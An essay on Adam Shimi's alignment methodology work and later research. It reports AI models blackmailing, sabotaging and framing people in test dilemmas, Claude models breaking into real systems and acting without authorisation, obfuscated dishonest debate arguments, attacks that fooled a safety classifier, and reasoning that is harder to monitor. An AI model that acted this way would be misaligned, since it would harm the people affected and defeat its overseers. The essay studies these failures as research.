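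Shimi accepted that Yudkowsky had probably overstated the case, but thought the main point still held, because Einstein could choose the right theory by checking a few numbers only if he had already ruled out nearly all the others. This is a reasonable defence of deep knowledge as a way of narrowing the options, but it gives less support to relying on deep knowledge alone. Einstein spent a year with the wrong equations despite his excellent principles, and he needed an observation to discover the mistake.

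### Should a deep theory make predictions?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on this. Yudkowsky drew strong conclusions about AGI from expected utility theory, and Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Ngo said that people easily overestimate how much the data favour an elegant theory that fits them, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. Shimi agreed in the comments that Yudkowsky and John Wentworth had not explained how anyone could show their theory to be wrong.

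Wentworth predicted how organisms would use resources. If the prediction failed, he expected biologists to find that the organism was doing something useful that nobody had understood yet. Shimi thought this sounded as though no failure could count against expected utility theory. Wentworth replied that a failure would count heavily against it if biologists investigated the anomaly and found nothing new. Another commenter compared this to a heat engine that seems to exceed the theoretical limit on efficiency, where physicists would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics.

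Wentworth's answer makes the theory testable, but somebody has to decide when the search has failed. Organisms do so many things that a determined biologist could nearly always suggest another hidden benefit. The test would be much stronger if the theorist said beforehand which assumption might be violated and how to detect the violation.

A commenter called dxu rejected the demand for predictions in some cases. Physicists can derive the conservation of energy from a symmetry, the fact that the laws of physics don't change over time. People who understand the derivation can no longer coherently imagine a world with our laws and no conservation of energy. To change their minds, a critic would have to find a flaw in the derivation or show that the laws lack the symmetry. General remarks about bias and prediction shouldn't persuade them much. dxu thought that someone who doubts an argument from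 evolution to AGI should likewise name a difference between the two and show that it undermines the conclusion.

Ngo replied that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have also proposed deep theories that link AGI to capitalism, to symbolic logic and to ethics, and by this standard we would have to believe each one until somebody refuted it. He didn't object to Yudkowsky trusting his own intuitions, but asked what other people should believe if they don't have time to acquire those intuitions.

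Shimi called dxu's comment the first clear explanation he had seen of how this kind of knowledge works and what could break it. In the same discussion he made a point closer to the real disagreement, which is that a principle can be true and still not suit the problem. Addition, for example, is sound but is the wrong tool for operations where the order matters. So anyone who applies expected utility theory or evolution to AGI has to show that it fits the way people build AI. The conservation of energy is a favourable example for dxu because physicists have published the derivation and anyone can check whether its assumptions hold. By contrast, Yudkowsky had told Ngo that conveying his understanding might take homework exercises, and that he had not worked out what they were.

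This remark annoyed another reader, who summarized Yudkowsky's side of the debates as "Trust me". The reader complained that Yudkowsky claimed to have done homework that others hadn't, but couldn't tell them what it was. Scientists, the reader wrote, publish their homework so that other people can look for flaws in it. Shimi said he had felt the same, and that this was a big reason he wrote the post. He didn't think Yudkowsky was hiding anything, because he had found explanations of deep knowledge scattered through the old essays. The three questions now gave readers at least a partial check. Using them would take a lot of work, but readers who chose not to do it would still have a way to check.

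That answers the charge of bad faith, but it gives the reader little reason to believe Yudkowsky's conclusions about alignment, because nobody in the exchange had applied the check to them. Ngo doubted that explaining the method would help. He thought researchers learn more when someone corrects their specific mistakes, and that philosophers of science have done little to improve science. Shimi replied that he instead wanted a researcher who already had the intuitions to explain how he got them.

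### Redwood's technique-focused strategy

Shimi based his post about Redwood on conversations with Buck Shlegeris, who worked there. He had expected researchers to start with something they want from an AGI, or with a possible fault such as deception, and then look for a simpler version to study. Shlegeris started with techniques, meaning methods that might align an AGI. As Shimi describes it, the strategy goes like this:

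1. Choose a promising technique that can be written as a machine-learning problem.
2. Replace the parts that nobody can train yet. Humans can do the job, or hand-written search, or current models on an easier task.
3. Try to solve the simplified problem.
4. If you fail, you have found a difficult part. If you succeed, you have gained skill at a part that you will need later.

Shimi usually ended with ways the strategy could fail, but here he couldn't find one. The technique might be a bad choice, but he had left that choice out of his account. If the simplified problem turned out too hard or too easy, researchers would still learn something and could adjust the next attempt. He thought this was because Redwood was practising rather than building an argument. One commenter did suggest a weakness, that a group could keep trying variations of the same not-quite-right idea.

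### The injury classifier

Redwood's own project is a good test of this. It used adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a model fail and developers then train the model on those failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) applied the technique to a story generator. Given three sentences of fan fiction, the system had to write one more without introducing a physical injury to anyone. One language model proposed sentences, and a second, a classifier with 304 million parameters, rejected those it judged to introduce an injury. The project counted any injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

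Humans played the adversary and also labelled the results. The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages and then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote passages that fooled it, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and finally contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round the team trained a new classifier with the new examples included. Contractors then needed about twice as long to fool it:

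| Average time to find a failure | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

On ordinary passages, the test showed no improvement, as the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious passages. Misses were rare mostly because the threshold was very strict. The classifier rejected any passage to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. This discarded around a quarter of the harmless passages, yet human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Two misses are also too few to measure reliability well, since they are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%.

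A few months later Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022) that the team's first blog post about the results had been too positive. They had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell, and they had fallen well short. After 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a colleague had produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious and let it through.

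The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the assisted attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of these attacks as harmless, although contractors had labelled most such passages injurious. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from the classifier detecting signs of the contractors' tricks. It could learn to flag those signs without getting better at recognising injuries in general.

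The strategy broke partly because of the simplified task. A classifier could fail because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. Using a bigger model would have helped with that, but it wouldn't have taught anyone much about alignment. The catastrophes that worried Redwood require a capable AI, for example one that hacks the data centre it runs on. dmz concluded that the team should have chosen a task in which only a competent model could cause the catastrophe. When researchers replace an AGI with something simpler, they can lose the difficulty they wanted to study.

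The failure was also hard to interpret. Shimi assumed that an unsolved problem reveals a difficult part, but Ziegler did not think the team had shown that adversarial training fails, because their own choices might explain the result. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting the assisted attacks, and they had rewarded contractors for borderline examples instead of blatant ones. Fixing this would have meant starting almost from scratch, so they moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check. In one sense this is the next attempt that Shimi expected to correct the first, but the team still had no answer to their original question.

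### Debate with humans in place of AIs

Shimi's other example of the strategy turned out better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue over a question in front of a human judge. The hope is that the honest debater can keep pointing to the weakest part of the other's argument until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried this with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions.

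They found several ways debaters could cheat and changed the rules to block them. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that has no access to the rest of the debate. The copy can't choose a meaning based on what came later, so it is likely to contradict the original.

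Barnes and Christiano could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a huge number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, because it has no factor below some value X and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which, so the honest debater can't point to the error. Each time the dishonest debater splits a claim into smaller ranges, the error gets harder to find. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick. But they could build arguments with the same flaw for every physics question they were studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones.

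Other researchers had already worried that debaters might face problems too hard to solve. The human experiments showed that ordinary dishonest debaters could often create such problems on purpose. The experiments revealed this without an advanced AI, which is the benefit Shimi claimed for the strategy. The strategy worked here because the difficulty comes from the rules of the debate and the debaters' limited ability to search, and humans have that limit too.

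### What theorists did with the difficulty

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator only gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to the error.

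If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the honest debater has a one-in-ten chance of attacking it under the old rules. Under the new rules, the estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 90%. The prover will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same one level further down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. A prover who can't find the flaw therefore gains very little by hiding it.

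The drawback is that an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. The proof therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. If only 50 studies out of 99 support the drug, one error is enough and ρ is 50. A proof in which all 99 steps must hold has a ρ of 99.

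An honest prover can win if its argument is stable and it can solve the argument's parts. A dishonest prover loses on average, even with an unstable argument, against an estimator that uses somewhat more computation. That extra computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim, so the guarantee is practical only when each step has few subclaims. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem faulty, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

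*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe. The argument requires a debate protocol without obfuscated arguments, and the sketch relies on the new protocol for this. But when Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes replied that it didn't solve the examples from the human experiments. The original difficulty was telling long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones, and rejecting both is always safe but doesn't distinguish them. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, and thought it possible that the human debaters could have found more stable arguments by using independent lines of evidence.

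Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) showed how much depends on that in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their simpler protocol, the second debater can either object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. Each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of hitting a false subclaim. Over three levels with ρ = 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 300 debates catch it 99% of the time. With ρ = 50, the guaranteed chance per debate drops to 1 in 125,000. They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgments only as answers to questions, without assuming anything about how those answers are related. Barnes and Christiano had suspected this from their experiments, and wrote that we may be able to trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find.

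In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The training did not produce truthful reasoning. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn from gradient-based training, and they argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. But they trained only very small models, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's labels, whereas the theorem concerns an estimator that need not know the right answers. As with the injury classifier, it is hard to tell whether the technique failed or the models were too weak to carry it out.

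## What became of the project at Conjecture, and how well has it held up?

Shimi's cookbook stopped at five posts, and they had a modest reception. On 4 May 2026 the Alignment Forum page for the collection, which he published as adamShimi, showed these figures:

| Subject of the post | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| The general argument | 40 | 9 |
| Selection theorems | 21 | 1 |
| Safety-capabilities tradeoffs | 5 | 0 |
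| Yudkowsky's deep knowledge | 34 | 2 |
| Redwood's experiments | 27 | 1 |

The score adds up members' votes. *Simulators*, a popular 2022 post about language models, has 141. But scores are weak evidence of influence, since people can use an idea without voting on it. The Forum's comment count also leaves out much of the discussion. It shows two comments on the Yudkowsky post, although readers argued about it at length on LessWrong, the larger site that carries the same material. Links are weak evidence too. *Simulators* and a survey of technical alignment research both link to a later post of Shimi's, but the links don't show that either used its method.

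Roman Leventov's *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) cites Shimi on why it is hard to gain knowledge in alignment, and urges the training programme for new alignment researchers to teach much more philosophy of science. Leventov added that independent researchers usually can't rely on the kind of experiments that AI companies run. But he disagreed with Shimi's claim that the field needs far more conceptual approaches than it has. He thought five to seven would be enough, perhaps fewer. He pictured each approach as covering part of the complexity of human values, and argued that once developers combine more than three or four sound ones, they have covered nearly all of it. He concluded that researchers should put most of their effort into making existing approaches practical. One of the programme's organisers disagreed with Shimi less than Leventov did, and saw some chance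 that only a radically new approach would work.

Leventov's argument holds only if the approaches fail under different conditions. If five of them assume that developers can correct a system after its first serious mistake, adding a sixth with the same assumption won't help much. Shimi had tried to list such shared assumptions the year before.

### Six assumptions

Early in that work, Shimi set aside two months for reading, mostly in the history and philosophy of science, and wrote about it in *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*. He said he had been miserable for weeks because he kept seeing problems that epistemic tools could solve and never had time to learn the tools. Among other things, he hoped to learn how to design experiments on present models that reveal something about AGI. He thought people had occasionally managed this, but nobody knew how to do it reliably. He planned several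 posts a week, and the collection contains six after the introduction. One reader was mildly sceptical of the move from alignment itself to thinking about thinking, and quoted a remark attributed to Richard Feynman that philosophy of science is about as useful to scientists as ornithology is to birds.

By June 2022 Shimi was working at Conjecture, a London company that had started in March to do alignment research. That month he published *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*. He took the term from three French sociologists, who used it for the habit of questioning the assumptions behind one's own methods. A sociologist who asks children to sort their games into three categories, for instance, will find three categories. Shimi lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing:

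- **Boundedness.** The problem has known limits. Engineers design a bridge for a certain range of loads, but nobody knows a useful upper limit on how capable an AI system could become. Most cryptography is secure only against attackers with limited computing power, and the standard methods would all fail against an attacker without that limit.
- **Direct access.** Researchers can experiment on the thing they want to understand. Shimi had already questioned this one in the cookbook.
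- **Iteration.** Researchers can fail safely and try again. Apollo engineers reached the Moon largely by testing equipment until it broke and then fixing it. This doesn't work if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.
- **Relaxed ergodicity.** An average over what a system might do now is a good guide to what it will do later. This often works for gas in a box. It fails for a system that steers towards particular outcomes, because such a system makes unlikely outcomes likely. An average over random chess moves, for example, tells you almost nothing about the positions a grandmaster will reach.
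- **Closedness.** Researchers can study the system in isolation. But an attacker may learn a computer's secrets by measuring how much power its processor uses, a detail that the mathematical description of a cipher leaves out.
- **Newtonian reactions.** The system responds to a push in a straightforward way. Cancer often doesn't: if a drug blocks some signalling pathways, the tumour may come to rely on others.

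Shimi was least happy with the last of these names and asked readers for a better one. Robert Kirk suggested "predictable dynamics". Shimi told Kirk that he meant the assumption that we can predict the effect of an intervention without understanding the mechanism in detail.

When one assumption fails, others can fail too. If nobody can put a limit on what a system can do, nobody can say how bad a failed first attempt would be, so iteration is no longer safe. Researchers then have to solve the problem before the system exists, so they can't wait for direct access. A system that exploits details outside the model, or works around interventions, also undermines relaxed ergodicity, because it has more ways to bring about outcomes that looked improbable.

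Shimi wants anyone who relies on one of the six to say so and defend it, but he doesn't ask readers to accept that all six fail. Conjecture's own view was that each fails by default, so researchers must either do without it or find a way to make it true. For example, a developer could enforce a limit on a system's capabilities. Shimi considers it wishful thinking to assume a limit only because it makes a proof work.

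The list is easier to reuse than the cookbook, where Shimi had to work out the weak points of each argument afresh. For example, human contractors attacked Redwood's injury classifier, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker with far more skill and time. A reader with the list would quickly find this boundedness problem. But the reader couldn't tell from the list how much the problem matters in a particular case, or which strategies still work when an assumption fails.

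In August 2022 Shimi said he wanted to work on that second gap at Conjecture. He complained that philosophers such as Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn had looked for rules that fit all of science, when a strategy might work in one field and fail in another. He gave the example of physicists, who tend to assume, when guessing the function behind some data, that it will be a dull one, such as a constant or an exponential. This usually works in physics, but it is a bad guess for advanced machine-learning tasks or social processes, where the functions are often much more complicated. He concluded that physicists owe their success partly to easy problems, and he wanted a toolbox that paired each strategy with the circumstances in which it works.

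### Methodological therapy

Later that year Shimi moved from studying published arguments to studying the researchers who make them. He and the rest of Conjecture's epistemology team, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux, interviewed a handful of alignment researchers, including Wentworth and Byrnes, about how they spent their time and what slowed them down. Shimi described the resulting plan in *Methodological Therapy*, where he admitted that the team had so far failed to make clear, either to itself or to sympathetic reviewers, how its work would have an impact.

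The activities that interviewees most often called difficult and resource-intensive were, in descending order of mentions, running experiments, formalising intuitions, unifying scattered insights and proving theorems, though Shimi gave no counts. The team's first reaction was that none of these is strictly necessary, although speeding them up would be the obvious way to help. Einstein found relativity without new experiments. Michael Faraday worked out the principles of electromagnetism from experiments and drawings of lines of force, without formal mathematics. The people who standardised temperature joined many scales and ranges by interpolation instead of unifying them. Complexity theorists have gathered evidence, but no proof, that P does not equal NP.

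The team suspected that some researchers were stuck because of a "cached methodology", a habit of thought about how research must proceed that they followed without realizing they had a choice. One example is the belief that you have to prove a statement to find out whether it is true. The idea comes from Gaston Bachelard, an early 20th-century French philosopher of science, who thought that science advances when scientists expose and reshape such habits. He compared the process to psychoanalysis. Einstein, for instance, had to notice and give up what physicists took for granted about simultaneity.

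In the team's version of the therapy, you first ask researchers what they are trying to find out and which habits they follow. You then search the history of science for other ways to reach the same aim. Before changing a habit, you ask what purpose it serves, because removing a useful one could slow the research.

A commenter with a doctorate in physics objected that each of the historical examples involved at least one of the four activities, so the examples might equally show that the activities matter. The commenter added that physicists divide the labour, and a theorist who runs no experiments depends on other people's. Shimi replied that he meant only that researchers don't always need any particular one of the four. The commenter thought this was obvious, unless a lot of scientists were going through the motions, and then recalled having done some of that as a doctoral student because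 of inexperience and pressure to publish. The commenter came to think that good epistemics depended above all on not having competing incentives.

Shimi's reply leaves the team with a much weaker claim than the one it started with. Faraday managed without formal mathematics, but a researcher who is stuck on a proof would still have to examine the problem itself to find out whether it can be solved without one. And if the commenter is right about the causes, exposing a habit won't remove the pressure that keeps it in place.

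Another commenter warned that a new method is rarely better in every respect, because researchers adapt the rest of their work to the old one. The commenter suggested trying the therapy on newcomers, because a failure with them would do less harm. Shimi preferred established researchers, because their past work would make it easier to judge whether he was helping. He planned a trial with Conjecture's interpretability team, which studied the insides of neural networks, and with the participants in a training programme called Refine. Conjecture doesn't appear to have published any results of the trial.

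### Refine and after

In 2022, Shimi ran Refine, an incubator at Conjecture meant to produce conceptual alignment researchers with their own, radically different research agendas. The five participants began with a week of reading and exercises on epistemology, including the six assumptions. By the end of the program, they had published about 25 posts.

In *What I Learned Running Refine* (November 2022), Shimi scored the programme at zero out of five on its original aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing ones. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training first. Shimi blamed his own choices. He had advertised on websites and chat groups where people already discussed AI risk, so he was never going to attract linguists or sociologists. He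 also wished he had made participants attack models of alignment early on, rather than mostly holding discussions. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and several alignment researchers told him the participants had come to understand the problem well.

This result is only weak evidence against his ideas about method, because radically new research agendas are rare. Even if a good programme led one participant in ten to such an agenda, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. Shimi had also come to doubt the programme's aim. He thought that training people to find new directions left the hard question of what to do about alignment to somebody else. He did not plan to run a second group and intended to return to the epistemology team.

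In a retrospective on its own work, published the day before Shimi's, Conjecture (2022) wrote that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It thought the epistemology work had clarified the company's strategy, but had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". It still planned to include epistemology in its next research agenda.

There seems to be no public record of what happened to the team after that. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published anonymously in June 2023, reports that Conjecture had replaced its first agenda, which included epistemology, with an attempt to build AI systems that think in human-like ways. By then Shimi had moved on from Refine to other projects. In May 2026 ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, listed him as a policy researcher.

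He has kept writing about method on a blog called *For Methods*, a reply to Paul Feyerabend's book *Against Method*. His essay *A Methodologist's Apology* offers an explanation for the trouble with dull functions. Shimi argues that most problems are too complicated to solve directly, so people rely on shortcuts, which work only where the world has some regularity to exploit. Cooks can usually do without scales because most cooking tolerates rough measurements, but baking doesn't. A method fails in a new field when that field lacks the regularity the method depends on.

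He illustrates the danger of not knowing the regularity with scurvy. The British navy had learned to prevent it with lemon juice, but nobody knew that vitamin C was the reason. People later switched to limes, and sailors on polar voyages were still dying of scurvy around 1910. An alignment technique that works for unknown reasons could fail in the same way when its users move to a stronger system. Readers of the cookbook would therefore do better to ask which regularity a strategy exploits and whether AGI will have it too. Shimi says he is still far from a full theory that could answer this.

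### Direct access in 2026

Two of the six assumptions are easier to test now than they were in 2022. Researchers still can't study an AI system that far exceeds people at everything, but they have much more relevant behaviour to examine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In a fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The models were deliberately run without their safeguards against hacking, and in the first three cases they had internet access only because the test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in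 pursuit of a narrow task.

Shimi opened with a comparison to a disease that had not appeared yet. These incidents look like early cases, and investigators can now ask what caused them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards such investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Lindsey also worries that the reasoning models write out before answering is becoming a worse source of evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Having a system to study therefore doesn't guarantee good access to it. As models become more like the ones Shimi worried about, researchers will have to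 depend more on tools that read a network's internal activity.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Relaxed ergodicity concerns the step from present behaviour to future behaviour. Nobody can test that step for a system that doesn't exist, but researchers can test whether training in one kind of situation changes what a model does in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved:

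| Added training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| The AI also gives its ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

The last result is surprising because in those examples the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, while in the test the AI has to act. The advice still worked as well as examples that closely resembled the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

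But a good score can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but Anthropic had trained it on similar dilemmas. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Judging it by the test alone would have been the mistake Shimi warned about.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised poorly. But Anthropic had been using the group's better methods since Claude Opus 4.5, so Lindsey's judgement suggests that those methods have not solved the problem.

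Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found one reason why such results are hard to predict. They trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. The same examples can evidently teach a model different lessons, depending on what it learned before. This also counts against the Newtonian assumption, because the intervention's effect depended on what was already inside the model.

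These experiments move between situations, whereas Shimi was mainly concerned with the move to much more capable systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a small step of that kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is evidence that a fix can still work on a larger model. However, the team chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, and a more capable system may develop faults that no benchmark measures.

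In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Shimi's team had interviewed in 2022, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Shimi is more pessimistic, remarking in *A Methodologist's Apology* that alignment has made "next to no progress in ten years", but he gives no argument for this. If he means work on existing models, his claim is hard to reconcile with a fall in misbehaviour from 22% to 1%. It is easier to defend if he means systems much more capable than people, because no experiment has yet shown that the methods used on existing models would work on them.
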